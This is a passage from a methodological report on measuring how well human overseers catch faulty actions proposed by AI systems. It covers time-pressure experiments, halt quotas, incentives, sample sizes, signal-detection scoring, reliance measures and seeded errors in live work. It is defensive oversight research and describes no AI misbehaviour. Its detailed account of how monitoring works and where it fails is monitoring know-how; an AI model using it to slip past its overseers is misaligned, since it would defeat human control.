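A limit creates pressure only if people would otherwise take longer. Van der Vegt and colleagues knew from earlier research that such questions took 6.1 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. They set limits of three, six and nine minutes, expecting these to be too short for 84%, 50% and 16% of questions. This method works if times are spread evenly around the average, but a few very slow answers often skew them. When the same participants answered unaided, they took 34 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 and a range of 7 to 403. A limit one standard deviation below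 that average would be four seconds, which is too short for every answer rather than 84% of them. It is safer to time people without a deadline and then choose a limit that, say, 80% of their decisions exceed.

A longer time window does not always make a task easier. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) reports an experiment on recognising objects in road traffic, in which people working without AI made errors in 20% of cases at 5 seconds, 15% at 6 and 8 seconds, and 38% at 10 seconds. The time limit at which accuracy starts to fall also varies, from eight seconds down to two in *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016). A pilot of the flood task with several time windows will show how difficult 10 and 30 seconds are.

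The two windows also make the sessions different lengths. If participants use all the time allowed, 60 cases take 10 minutes with the short window and 30 with the long one, so the people with more time per case also work longer and may tire. Adding pauses to the short-window sessions would equalise the length but give the hurried group a rest. Spreading the faults evenly through the session at least lets researchers check whether the groups already differ in the first third.

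### Making something else scarce

A halt quota can hide how many faults people notice. With three halts and six faults, someone who spots every fault can halt only half of them. If only halts counted as catches, the quota would seem to make people less observant. The flood study therefore allows unlimited overrides and counts both overrides and halts as catches. After each decision, with the clock stopped, participants also say whether the proposal looked faulty, which separates those who missed a fault from those who saw it and saved their halt. This question may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. Comparing them with a small extra group that never gets the question would measure that effect.

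A simulation can require participants to give up points or time for information. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) describes a game in which the health of disaster victims stayed hidden until the player pressed a key to ask the AI. Each request leaves a record of what the person wanted to know and when. This is a good way to study whether people check when the benefit justifies the lost points or time, but participants who request different information are no longer judging the same evidence.

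A competing task, such as answering radio messages, takes attention away without shortening the time allowed for a decision. Researchers have to score and reward the competing task too, because otherwise participants can neglect it.

When decisions draw on the same supplies, each one affects the next. Carnegie Mellon University's *Decision-Making Games* include Firechief, where a few fire trucks and helicopters run out of water and have to refill, and the Water Purification Plant, where only 5 of 46 pumps can run at once. Parakh and Feigh gave players five aircraft to divide between attack and defence, with 30 seconds for each decision while the battle continued. Such games let players experience the consequences of using something up too early, but make it hard to trace a bad result to one decision. Parakh and Feigh's players had this trouble too. After a bad game, they often changed when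 they launched attacks, although the timing of their defence mattered more.

The flood study changes only the window and the quota, so that any difference between the groups can be traced to those changes. Imposing several shortages at once would be more realistic.

### Participants and pay

Online platforms supply hundreds of participants quickly, though not all of them can do the task. Of the 207 people in the first alien experiment, 44 failed the practice questions. Students are easy to reach, and *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a classroom experiment in which they played an ordering game. In one version, the AI placed the orders itself and players could give it guidance every four rounds. This is a simple way to simulate supervising a running system. Professionals have the knowledge the real job uses, but they are expensive and few. It makes sense to use online participants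 to find faults in the design before using up the agency's own staff.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with an AI. Of the 88 that described payment, 47 combined a fixed amount with a bonus, and most of the others mentioned only a fixed amount. Researchers seldom explained how they chose the sum. Workers paid only a fixed amount can earn it fastest by accepting everything the AI recommends.

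A bonus for accuracy can pay participants well for doing nothing. If 10% of cases contain faults, someone who accepts everything is still right 90% of the time. Prizes for the best performer may be too small to matter. Swaroop and colleagues offered $3 to the top participant in each of eight conditions, an average of about eight cents per person on top of a $7 fee.

The bonus should reflect the losses the agency cares about. In the flood study, participants might start with £4 and lose 50p for each miss and 10p for each halt. An override would deduct up to 50p, depending on how many households the substitute fails to serve. A participant who accepts every recommendation would keep £1, one who halts only the six faults would keep £3.40, and one who has unlimited halts and uses them on every recommendation would keep nothing.

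A simulation can also reward independent effort directly. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a scheme that doubles this reward on cases where human judgment adds the most. An agency that might introduce such a bonus should test it as a separate condition. If the agency won't pay its overseers this way, using the scheme in the simulation would make them look more careful than they will be on the job.

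### What participants know

Participants need to understand what each button does, how many halts remain and what happens when time runs out. A quiz before the first case can check this. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, asked participants whether they could change a prediction after seeing the AI's advice. Participants also need to know that misses and needless interventions both lose points, as Canale and Soulis told their AI supervisors.

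Deciding what to tell participants about the AI's reliability is harder. Hua and colleagues told participants, truthfully, that the system would be right 92.3% of the time. Disclosing the accuracy gives everyone the same initial expectation, so differences in behaviour don't come from different guesses. But real overseers often have no such figure, or have one measured on different data. If the agency will give its staff a measured error rate, the simulation should give participants one too. Participants shouldn't be told that there are exactly six faults, because anyone who found six could stop looking.

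People who get feedback after each case learn what faults look like and become better at spotting them than overseers who rarely find out whether they were right. The flood study should therefore withhold feedback until the end, unless the agency plans to provide it on the job. Researchers who conceal something from participants, such as the purpose of the study, should have an ethics board approve the plan beforehand and explain what they concealed afterwards.

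### Piloting and preregistration

A pilot study should first show that people can find the faults when they have no deadline. If they catch only 60% with unlimited time, a low detection rate at 10 seconds may be due more to obscure faults than to time pressure. A task can also be too easy, which is apparently why the first version of the face-matching study failed.

The pilot also has to check that participants felt the pressure. Van der Vegt and colleagues distinguish a time constraint, which is a deadline, from time pressure, which exists only if the deadline causes stress. They asked participants after every question whether they had had enough time. In *The impact of framing effects, competitive state, and time pressure*, tennis players rated the pressure on a seven-point scale, and the averages were 6.8 with high pressure and 1.2 with low. In *How time pressure disrupts inhibitory control*,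 which used a different scale, the averages were about 46 with a time limit and 29 without. Those ratings varied so much that some people must have felt less pressure with a limit than others did without one.

A high rating of time pressure may only mean that the participant noticed the clock, so researchers should also check behaviour. In the flood study, people with 10 seconds should open fewer district reports, decide closer to the deadline and time out more often. To check the quota, researchers can ask participants how many halts they have left and see whether people with three halts use fewer early on.

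These measures show whether the pressure worked, but the main analysis should still compare people by the time window they were assigned. Van der Vegt and colleagues instead grouped answers by how much pressure people reported. A hard question can make any deadline feel tight, so the "high pressure" group may have contained more hard questions, which may explain part of its poor performance.

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting data, so that researchers can't choose the most flattering analysis later. For the flood study, the plan should fix the number of participants, the main comparison, what counts as a catch, how to treat timeouts and whom to exclude. Exclusions need particular care. Swaroop and colleagues removed people who spent less than three seconds on at least three questions, which is sensible for puzzles, but in a study of oversight, someone who approves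 a delivery in two seconds may be showing the behaviour the agency fears. Hua and colleagues used a better check, an obvious case for which participants saw no AI decision. Failing it suggests inattention to the whole study, whereas following bad advice may only show reliance on the AI.

The plan should also list what the software will record. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery afterwards. In the flood study, recovery would mean the number of households served in the end, which takes bad substitutes into account.

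### How many people and how many faults

Each person faces only six faults, so the study can't rank individuals. If someone's true catch rate is 50%, the standard error of their measured rate (roughly, how far it typically lies from the true one) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6), or about 20 percentage points. Someone who catches three of the six could easily have a true rate of 30% or 70%.

With 120 people in a condition there are 720 faults, and the same formula gives a standard error of about 0.02. But the formula assumes that the 720 decisions are independent, and they aren't, because each person makes six of them and some people are better than others. If true catch rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 between people, the standard error is √((0.04 + 0.21/6) / 120), or 0.025. With two such groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points at the usual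 5% significance level. To test whether the quota does more harm when the window is short, they must compare two differences, and the smallest effect they can detect with the same 80% chance is 14 percentage points. The full study has four conditions, so it needs 480 people.

If the same 120 people did all four conditions, each person could be compared with themselves, which would remove many of the differences between people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, detected an effect of time pressure this way with only 28 participants. But four sets of 60 cases could take 80 minutes, and the effects of pressure can last after it ends. In the first alien experiment, people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared, so Swaroop and colleagues ran a second one with separate groups. For this reason, each person in the flood study should have only one window.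 Each could still try both quotas, in random order, if two sets of cases don't tire the 30-second group too much.

In a good system, far fewer than 10% of actions may be faulty. At 1%, more than half of the participants would meet no fault in 60 cases. They would need 600 cases to meet six on average, which takes up to five hours with the long window. Researchers can instead plant a single fault in each person's session. The fault then comes as a surprise, but each person supplies only one catch or miss. Assuming a 50% catch rate and the same variation between people, the trade-off looks like this:

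| Faults per person in 60 cases | People per condition | Standard error | Difference detectable with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 0.050 | 20 points |
| 6 | 120 | 0.025 | 10 points |
| 1 | 120 | 0.046 | 18 points |
| 1 | 390 | 0.025 | 10 points |

Making faults rare roughly triples the number of people needed. The agency could run all four conditions with six faults per person, then repeat only the most important comparison with one fault per person. If the 10-second window harms performance by a similar amount in both studies, the agency has less reason to worry that frequent faults distorted the main study.

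### C.O.R.A., an existing platform

An agency may not have to build all this from scratch. The AI Institute for Societal Decision Making at Carnegie Mellon University worked with the American Red Cross to develop Collaborative Operations & Resource Management with Agentic AI (C.O.R.A.), a disaster game. Players distribute emergency shelter, food and specialist staff while floods spread and infrastructure fails. The university's *News and Events* lists it as a finalist for a learning-game award in June 2026, and the university offers a demonstration version.

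Dai and Gottron's *Development of a Disaster Simulation Research & Training Platform* describes a game with features that would suit the flood study. Hazards, supplies and evacuees move across a map grid. Researchers can define new tasks and events without rewriting the core program, and the software logs each decision and each change in the game. AI agents offer suggestions with explanations in a chat window. Researchers can alter those suggestions to see how players respond, and so could plant faults at a chosen rate.

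Much of the design work would remain. Dai and Gottron describe AI agents that advise a player, while the agency's AI acts until someone stops it, so the study might need a new mode with a halt button and a quota. Events in the game affect later events, which makes it harder to give everyone identical cases and to identify which decision was faulty. Researchers could solve both problems by freezing the game at 60 prepared moments and asking for one decision at each. This would remove the unfolding disaster that makes C.O.R.A. attractive, but a later study could restore it. Dai and Gottron report no results from participants, so there is no evidence yet that performance in the game predicts performance in a real disaster.

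### From the simulation to real oversight

Unlike an overseer on her four-hundredth uneventful shift, people in a study of AI oversight expect the AI to fail, because they can guess why they are being watched. The simulation therefore probably overstates how many faults the overseer will catch, though frequent false alarms could make real staff more suspicious than volunteers. It helps to tell participants that the study is about something else, such as the layout of the delivery screen. Once staff are at work, the organisation can also place deliberate faults, called seeded errors, among their real cases, with a safeguard that stops any they miss from taking effect.

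Low stakes distort behaviour in ways that are harder to predict. Kaur and colleagues warn that payment can become participants' main motive, in place of the imagined importance of the decision. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made diagnoses with AI support under higher or lower stakes. The higher-stakes group took longer, and the relation between decision time and reliance on the AI differed between the groups. Both groups reported about the same trust in the AI, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference. A £4 bonus makes participants care somewhat, but it can't reproduce the fear of leaving a flooded district without water.

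Sessions are also short. The face-matching study took about 22 minutes on average, and the search-and-rescue game had three 15-minute rounds. Fysh and Bindemann still found that performance worsened as the session went on, separately from the effect of the time limits. But sessions this short can't show what happens when months of watching erode a skill, or when colleagues start to treat approval as a formality. Repeated sessions over several weeks would capture some of these effects, though some participants will drop out.

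Novices may react to pressure differently from professionals, who can recognise familiar situations as the fire commanders did. Van der Vegt and colleagues reported similar patterns among medical students, physicians and nurses, but their 109 participants included only 16 physicians and 8 nurses, too few to rule out a substantial difference. Professionals can also do badly in a simulation that leaves out the cues they normally use. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied AI support for time-critical decisions with emergency medicine providers. The agency should likewise repeat its main comparison using participants who have run relief operations.

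Some researchers hope to simulate the participants as well. In *Cognitive AI*, Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues describe the Carnegie Mellon institute's aim of using algorithms to reproduce how people decide. Dai and Gottron plan to give C.O.R.A.'s agents human-like flaws such as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. A language model used in place of a person can complete thousands of sessions overnight, but telling it that it has ten seconds doesn't reduce its reading time. The supervisors in *ReplayRCA* had no deadline and received the task, the agent's tools and a record of everything it had done so far, which is more than a hurried person would take in.

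Language models are still useful for testing the software, finding ambiguous cases and checking that the bonus doesn't reward accepting everything. Before using one to predict human catch rates, researchers should test its predictions on a condition that people have already completed and that was not in its training data or prompts. The predictions would have to match people's misses, false alarms and the change in performance between the 30-second and 10-second limits, since a model can match the average for the wrong reasons.

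## Scoring oversight decisions

Simulations and working control rooms log which AI actions overseers accepted, overrode and halted. The easiest figure to calculate from these logs is the override rate, defined here as the share of AI actions that the overseer replaced or stopped, while the approval rate is the share accepted. Neither rate means much without a record of which actions were faulty. If 10 of 100 actions are faulty, an overseer who stops only those 10 has an override rate of 10%, but so does one who stops 10 sound actions and lets every faulty one through.

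Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants made the right decision in 62% to 67% of cases, depending on how the AI presented its advice, so every group would have done better by accepting all of it.

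Asking overseers how much they trust the AI doesn't help score their decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on an AI in the right cases. Someone may distrust a system but follow it because they have no alternative. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) tested 780 employees and found practically no correlation (−0.007) between trust in AI and the number of correct decisions.

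### Sensitivity and criterion

Scoring an overseer's decisions requires both her catch rate, the share of faulty actions that she overrides or halts, and her false-alarm rate, the share of sound actions that she blocks or replaces. Suppose the water company rechecks 1,000 proposals and finds that 100 were faulty. Its overseer had plenty of time to review them, and she stopped 70 of the faulty proposals and 90 of the 900 sound ones. On a similar batch that she reviewed in a hurry, she stopped 50 faulty proposals and 45 sound ones.

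Her override rate fell from 16% to 9.5%, which happened to be close to the true share of faults. Her overall accuracy rose from 88% to 90.5% because sound proposals are so common that she avoided more false alarms than she missed additional faults. Accepting everything would have scored 90%. Someone looking only at these figures would conclude that hurrying did no harm.

Hurrying could have lowered her catch rate by making her worse at telling faulty proposals from sound ones, or by making her more reluctant to intervene. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues also apply to monitoring AI, measures these two effects separately. It assumes that each proposal arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer, and that she intervenes when her suspicion passes a cut-off. Faulty proposals arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound ones arouse more than some faulty ones. Sensitivity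 (d′) is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average suspicion aroused by faulty proposals and by sound ones. The criterion (c) is how far her cut-off lies above the midpoint between those averages. It is positive when she is reluctant to intervene and negative when she is quick to intervene.

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.524 for 70%, −1.282 for 10% and −1.645 for 5%. The unhurried overseer therefore has a d′ of 0.524 + 1.282, or 1.81, and a c of 0.38. The hurried overseer has a d′ of 1.64 and a c of 0.82.

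If hurrying had made her just as reluctant to intervene but left her sensitivity unchanged, she would have caught 53% of the faults. Her greater reluctance therefore explains about 17 of the 20 percentage points she lost, and her poorer sensitivity about 3. Clearer instructions about when to intervene would probably help more than a better display, which a manager might buy after seeing only that she caught fewer faults.

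The same calculation helps to explain the car-price experiment. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict, while a second also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. The fuller display mostly made people readier to accept the AI's advice, and they scored better because the advice was usually right. The catch rate was 44% in the first group and 35% in the second, and the false-alarm rate was 32% and 23%. These rates give a d′ of 0.31 for the first group and 0.38 for the second, and a c of 0.31 and 0.56.

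Accuracy can also stay the same while the criterion shifts. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. People who received AI recommendations were about as accurate overall as people who worked alone, but needed less evidence before saying the theme was there.

The meaning of a negative c depends on what a study counts as a hit, so readers need to check that definition before comparing published values. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, counts rejecting a flawed recommendation as a hit, so a negative c means readiness to reject, as it does in this report. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts taking correct advice as a hit, so a negative c means readiness to follow the AI.

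### How suspicious an overseer should be

The right criterion depends on how common faults are and how much each error loses. Applying the expected-loss rule to many cases at once gives the best value:

best c = ln( (share sound / share faulty) × (loss per false alarm / loss per miss) ) / d′

Suppose 10% of proposals are faulty, a miss loses 50 and a false alarm loses 1. The ratio of sound to faulty proposals is 9, and 9 × 1/50 is 0.18. Dividing the natural logarithm of 0.18, which is −1.71, by her unhurried d′ of 1.81 gives a best criterion c of about −0.95. Her actual criterion was 0.38 when she was unhurried and 0.82 when she hurried, so she was too lenient both times.

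| Overseer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 | 1.59 |
| Hurried | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 | 2.55 |
| Unhurried, best criterion | 97% | 52% | 1.81 | −0.95 | 0.63 |
| Hurried, best criterion | 97% | 59% | 1.64 | −1.04 | 0.68 |

The unhurried overseer's loss of 1.59 is the sum of 10% × 30% × 50 for misses and 90% × 10% × 1 for false alarms. If the hurried overseer used the best criterion, she would lose less than half of what the unhurried one loses now. On these assumptions, persuading her to intervene more readily would reduce losses more than giving her extra time.

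With the best criterion, she would also block about half of all sound proposals. Few organisations would tolerate that, and for those that wouldn't, a false alarm probably loses more than 1. Blocking every proposal would lose only 0.90 per case, less than the unhurried overseer loses now. If the company finds that absurd, it should recheck its loss figures before it blames her. It should also check the fault rate, because if only 1% of proposals were faulty, the best c would be 0.38, the value she uses when she isn't rushed.

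If the overseer used the best criterion for intervening, only about 17% of her interventions would stop a real fault. At present 44% do, and 53% do when she hurries. A company that judges its overseers by how often their interventions are justified will teach them to intervene too rarely.

The predicted 97% also depends on the assumption of bell curves. If the faults she misses look exactly like sound proposals, she will catch them only as often as she blocks sound ones, however suspicious she becomes. The company can test this by having her rate her suspicion of each proposal from 1 to 5 for a while. It can then count the catches and false alarms she would have had at each cut-off, and see whether a lower cut-off would have caught the faults she missed.

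### Small numbers and mixed groups

The formulas give no finite score if an overseer catches every fault or none, because z is infinite at 100% and at 0%. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of catches or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026). Someone who catches all six faults in the flood study then has a catch rate of 6.5/7, or 93%. Someone who catches 60 out of 60 would have a rate of 99% and a d′ about 0.9 higher, even though both caught every fault. Corrected scores are therefore comparable only between people who faced similar numbers of faults.

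Six faults are too few to score one person, as the flood study's calculations showed. With six faults, the uncertainty in a measured catch rate of 50% can change d′ by about 1.

Pooling decisions from several overseers gives a larger sample but can understate how well they tell faults from sound actions. Suppose one overseer catches 94% of faults and blocks 39% of sound actions, while another catches 32% and blocks 1%. Each has a d′ of about 1.8. If they handle equal shares of the work, their combined rates are 63% and 20%, which give a d′ of only 1.2. The pooled d′ is lower because the two differ in how much suspicion they need before blocking an action. It is better to estimate the measures for each person and then average them, or to use a statistical model that allows people to differ.

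### Measures of reliance

Studies of AI advice often use a different set of measures. The person decides first, then sees the AI's recommendation and can change her answer, which lets researchers see what the advice changed. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they examined.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no decisions, the AI is right 80 times. In those 80 cases, the overseer's first answer is wrong 20 times, and she switches to the AI's correct advice in 15 of them. In the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, her first answer is right 10 times, and she sticks to it in 4 of them. In the other 10, she makes the same mistake as the AI and keeps her answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the first four measures below.

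| Measure | What it counts | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI | 91 of 100 | Includes cases where she would have agreed anyway |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer after disagreeing at first | 21 of 30 | Mixes good switches with bad ones |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to correct advice when she was wrong | 15 of 20 | Covers only cases where the AI was right |
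| Relative self-reliance | Refusals of wrong advice when she was right | 4 of 10 | Leaves out faults she didn't see at first |
| Catch rate | All faulty advice that she rejected | 4 of 20 | Doesn't show whether the advice changed her mind |

Her relative self-reliance of 40% is twice her catch rate because it excludes the ten mistakes she shared with the AI. Those mistakes may be the most worrying for someone in charge of safety.

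Over-reliance has more than one definition. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI, which would give her an over-reliance rate of 6 in 10. Counting every acceptance of wrong advice would make it 16 in 20.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of switching to correct advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. This overseer's ratio is 75% divided by 60%, or 1.25. A ratio of 1 would mean she switched equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. The ratio doesn't show how often she switches, since someone who switches to 5% of correct advice and 4% of wrong advice also scores 1.25.

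When the decision is a quantity, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's. If a flood supervisor would have sent 200 blankets, the AI proposes 400 and she settles on 300, the weight is 0.5 because she moved half the distance. Whether she was right to move depends on how many blankets the district needed.

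All of these measures except the agreement fraction and the catch rate require the overseer to record a first decision. An overseer with twelve seconds rarely has time to do this, and requiring it may change how carefully she looks at the proposal.

### Where a review breaks down

A catch rate doesn't show why an overseer missed a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced how people reviewed a coding agent's work from the first check to the final repair. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they often accepted plausible output without examining it and sometimes realised this only when something visibly failed.

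The main experiment had 36 participants with at least basic Python programming skills. Each completed six short tasks, in which the agent wrote a function directly into a file. Participants could submit the code only after it passed a set of automatic checks, which the researchers told them covered only basic functionality. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a visible failure that the checks reported, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants did one task of each kind, saw their results, and then did a second round of three. The order of the conditions varied between participants.

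One silent-defect task produced no usable data, which left 71. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%.

| Stage reached | All 71 | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
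| Fixed it after passing through these stages | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Very few participants did nothing. More reviews failed at the second stage than at any other, with 23 remaining generic. In these, participants did things like rerun the example they had been given or ask the agent to check its own code. In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose that defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Five reviews examined a sensible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, participants saw the result that revealed the defect but didn't understand what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

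An organisation that counts tests run or files opened would have rated most of these reviews as active oversight. Recording whether a check could have exposed the fault is more informative, but it requires knowing the fault beforehand, so it works only with planted faults or past cases.

Participants fixed 51% of defects in the second round, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but more of their checks addressed the task's real risks and they interpreted the results better. After allowing for differences between tasks, the improvement was statistically clear for recognising and fixing the defect, but not for choosing a relevant check or producing revealing evidence.

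Practice and the results that participants saw between rounds may each explain part of the gain, but the experiment can't separate their effects because every participant saw the results. Some participants had also become suspicious. One who had failed a task in the first round thought that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants needlessly changed correct code, so readers can't calculate d′ and c for the two rounds or tell whether people became better at recognising defects, more suspicious of everything, or both.

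The effect of a visible failure was less certain. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. One success may be enough to relax people again, but those 11 cases came from only six participants, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Fix rates also varied widely between tasks. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in a task about overlapping class times, with about 12 attempts at each task. A different set of six tasks could easily have made the overall rate of 39% much higher or lower. Any catch rate, whether from a laboratory or a control room, depends on the particular mix of faults.

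### A test of performance under AI advice

Dissanayake and colleagues studied one kind of work in detail, while Mizrak and colleagues tried to build a general test that could compare individuals. The test has 24 workplace scenarios, such as choosing a supplier or planning stock. In each, participants read the evidence and make a first decision, then see an AI's recommendation, judge it and make a final decision. They also rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The recommendation is wrong in half of the scenarios. Eight scenarios focus on detecting the AI's errors, eight on combining its advice with other evidence, and eight on adjusting how much to rely on it.

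The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, had ten experts review them and interviewed 20 employees about the wording. They then tried the scenarios on 120 more employees, dropped the six weakest and gave the resulting test to employed adults in Türkiye. The final scores are internally consistent (reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). The three groups of scenarios overlap so much that they seem to measure mostly one general ability. Scores rose with reasoning ability (a correlation of 0.46) and working memory (0.34), but hardly at all with how often people used AI.

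The best evidence that the test measures something useful is its correlation of 0.41 with a separate six-question task on organisational decisions. Test scores also explained a further 10% of the variation in task scores after the researchers had allowed for background, experience, cognitive ability and self-reported relation to AI. However, participants took both tests in the same session, and both were questionnaires. Nobody has yet shown that high scorers catch more faults at work, or that the same person would get a similar score a month later. Scores may also mean slightly different things in different occupations. Mizrak and colleagues recommend the test for research and staff development, but advise against using it to hire, promote or dismiss anyone.

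The total score has another drawback for choosing overseers, because two people with the same total could fail in opposite ways, one by accepting every recommendation and the other by rejecting sound ones. Someone who accepted every recommendation should get 12 of the 24 decisions right, close to the participants' average of 11.4. Separate scores for sound and faulty recommendations would distinguish the two kinds of failure.

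The test also provides little evidence about time pressure. Only six scenarios imposed it, always the same six, so its effect can't be separated from that of their content. People accepted wrong advice in 31% of the time-pressured cases and 35% of the others, but this difference doesn't show that pressure is harmless.

### Time, confidence and workload

Speed is essential when the decision window is short, but the average time to intervene is a poor measure of it because it leaves out missed faults. An overseer who catches only the two most obvious of ten faults, after three seconds each, will look faster than one who catches eight after an average of six seconds. It is better to report the share of all faults that the overseer stopped within, say, 5, 10 and 12 seconds of the evidence appearing.

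Review time is just as hard to interpret. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. But in the test by Mizrak and colleagues, correct answers came about 6% faster than wrong ones. A long review can reflect careful work or confusion, so a minimum reading time would show little more than that overseers had waited.

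Confidence can be compared directly with results. Participants in that test were 61.5% confident on average but right 47.5% of the time, an overconfidence gap of 14 percentage points. The gap was 22 points when the AI gave wrong advice and sounded sure of it. In the coding experiment, people who missed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Seeing their results from the first round barely changed that. So an overseer's assurance that she has checked a case is weak evidence that the case is sound.

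Confidence ratings can be perfectly calibrated and still not help find the faulty actions a reviewer missed. If 10% of actions are faulty, a reviewer who accepts every action and always says she is 90% sure her decision is right has confidence that matches her accuracy, even though she catches no faulty actions. Her ratings help only if they are lower for the decisions she gets wrong, because a colleague can then recheck those first.

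Mizrak and colleagues report, among other measures, the average absolute gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This measure can reward overstated confidence. Someone who is right 90% of the time scores 0.18 for honestly reporting 90% confidence and a better 0.10 for claiming to be certain. The Brier score is a safer choice because it squares each gap before averaging, which gives the same person 0.09 for reporting 90% and 0.10 for claiming certainty.

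Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative than their confidence. They rated their thoroughness 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.5 when they missed it. But the ratings were useful mainly for comparisons within the same person, since someone who always gave high ratings was not necessarily more careful than others.

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. A manager can use it to spot a shift that is too hard, but not to tell whether oversight is working, because the least demanding way to review proposals is to approve them all. People also fill it in afterwards, so their ratings for a quiet hour may not reflect a frantic half-minute within it. Dissanayake and colleagues used it after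 every task, but their paper doesn't report the results. They also recorded heart rate, breathing and eye movements, but none of these reliably distinguished reviews that found the defect from those that missed it.

### Seeded errors in live work

In live work, nobody knows what share of faults overseers catch, because there is no list of the ones they missed. Seeded errors help because the organisation knows where it placed them and can record whether the overseer stops each one.

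Suppose one overseer reviews 500 actions per shift and the organisation adds one seed per 100. The organisation needs about 81 seeds to estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. One person would need 17 shifts to review that many. A team of ten could do it in two, but the result would then describe the team, and would be less exact if its members differ widely. At 30 seconds each, the 81 seeds take about 40 minutes of review time from real cases, and they should count towards any cap on an overseer's workload. Someone also has to write convincing seeds and keep them out of the records that managers use to judge the AI.

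The greatest danger is that a missed seed takes effect. With a 70% catch rate, overseers will miss about 24 of the 81 seeds. If a separate safeguard meant to block those commands fails once in 1,000 times, there is about a 2.4% chance that a seed does real damage. It is safer to show the seed only on the overseer's screen and never connect it to the pumps. The software can then quietly discard an override or cancellation of that one command. It shouldn't discard an order to stop the whole system, because the overseer may have noticed something real at the same moment. If halts are limited, the overseer should get back any halt used on a seed.

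Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. If 1% of real actions are faulty, adding one seeded fault per 100 actions roughly doubles the number of faults overseers see. They may become more suspicious, as the participant who expected a trap did, and then catch a higher share of faults than they would without seeds. The organisation can test for this by alternating periods with and without seeds and comparing how often overseers intervene in real cases.

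The opposite reaction is more dangerous. An overseer who has seen many harmless seeded test cases may take a real emergency for another test and respond slowly. Staff should know that seeds exist but be unable to recognise one before they decide. If managers punish people for missing seeds, overseers have a reason to block anything odd or to warn each other. They have less reason to do either if managers use the results to judge the queue, the display and the staffing.

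Finally, seeds measure only how well overseers catch the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. The coding experiment suggests how much that choice matters, so the mix of seeded faults should stay the same from month to month and resemble the faults in past incidents. To find other kinds, someone with more time has to re-examine a random sample of real actions that overseers accepted. This is slow because misses are rare. If 1% of actions are faulty and overseers catch 70% of those, a thousand accepted actions contain only about three misses. Re-examining a sample of blocked actions is quicker and gives the false-alarm rate, which seeds can't measure.

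## What short deadlines and scarce resources do to the decision

In the invented water-company figures, the hurried overseer missed more faults mainly because she became more reluctant to intervene. One explanation comes from models in which people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold. In these models, a deadline lowers the threshold, and advice moves the starting point closer to one answer.

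### A threshold and a head start

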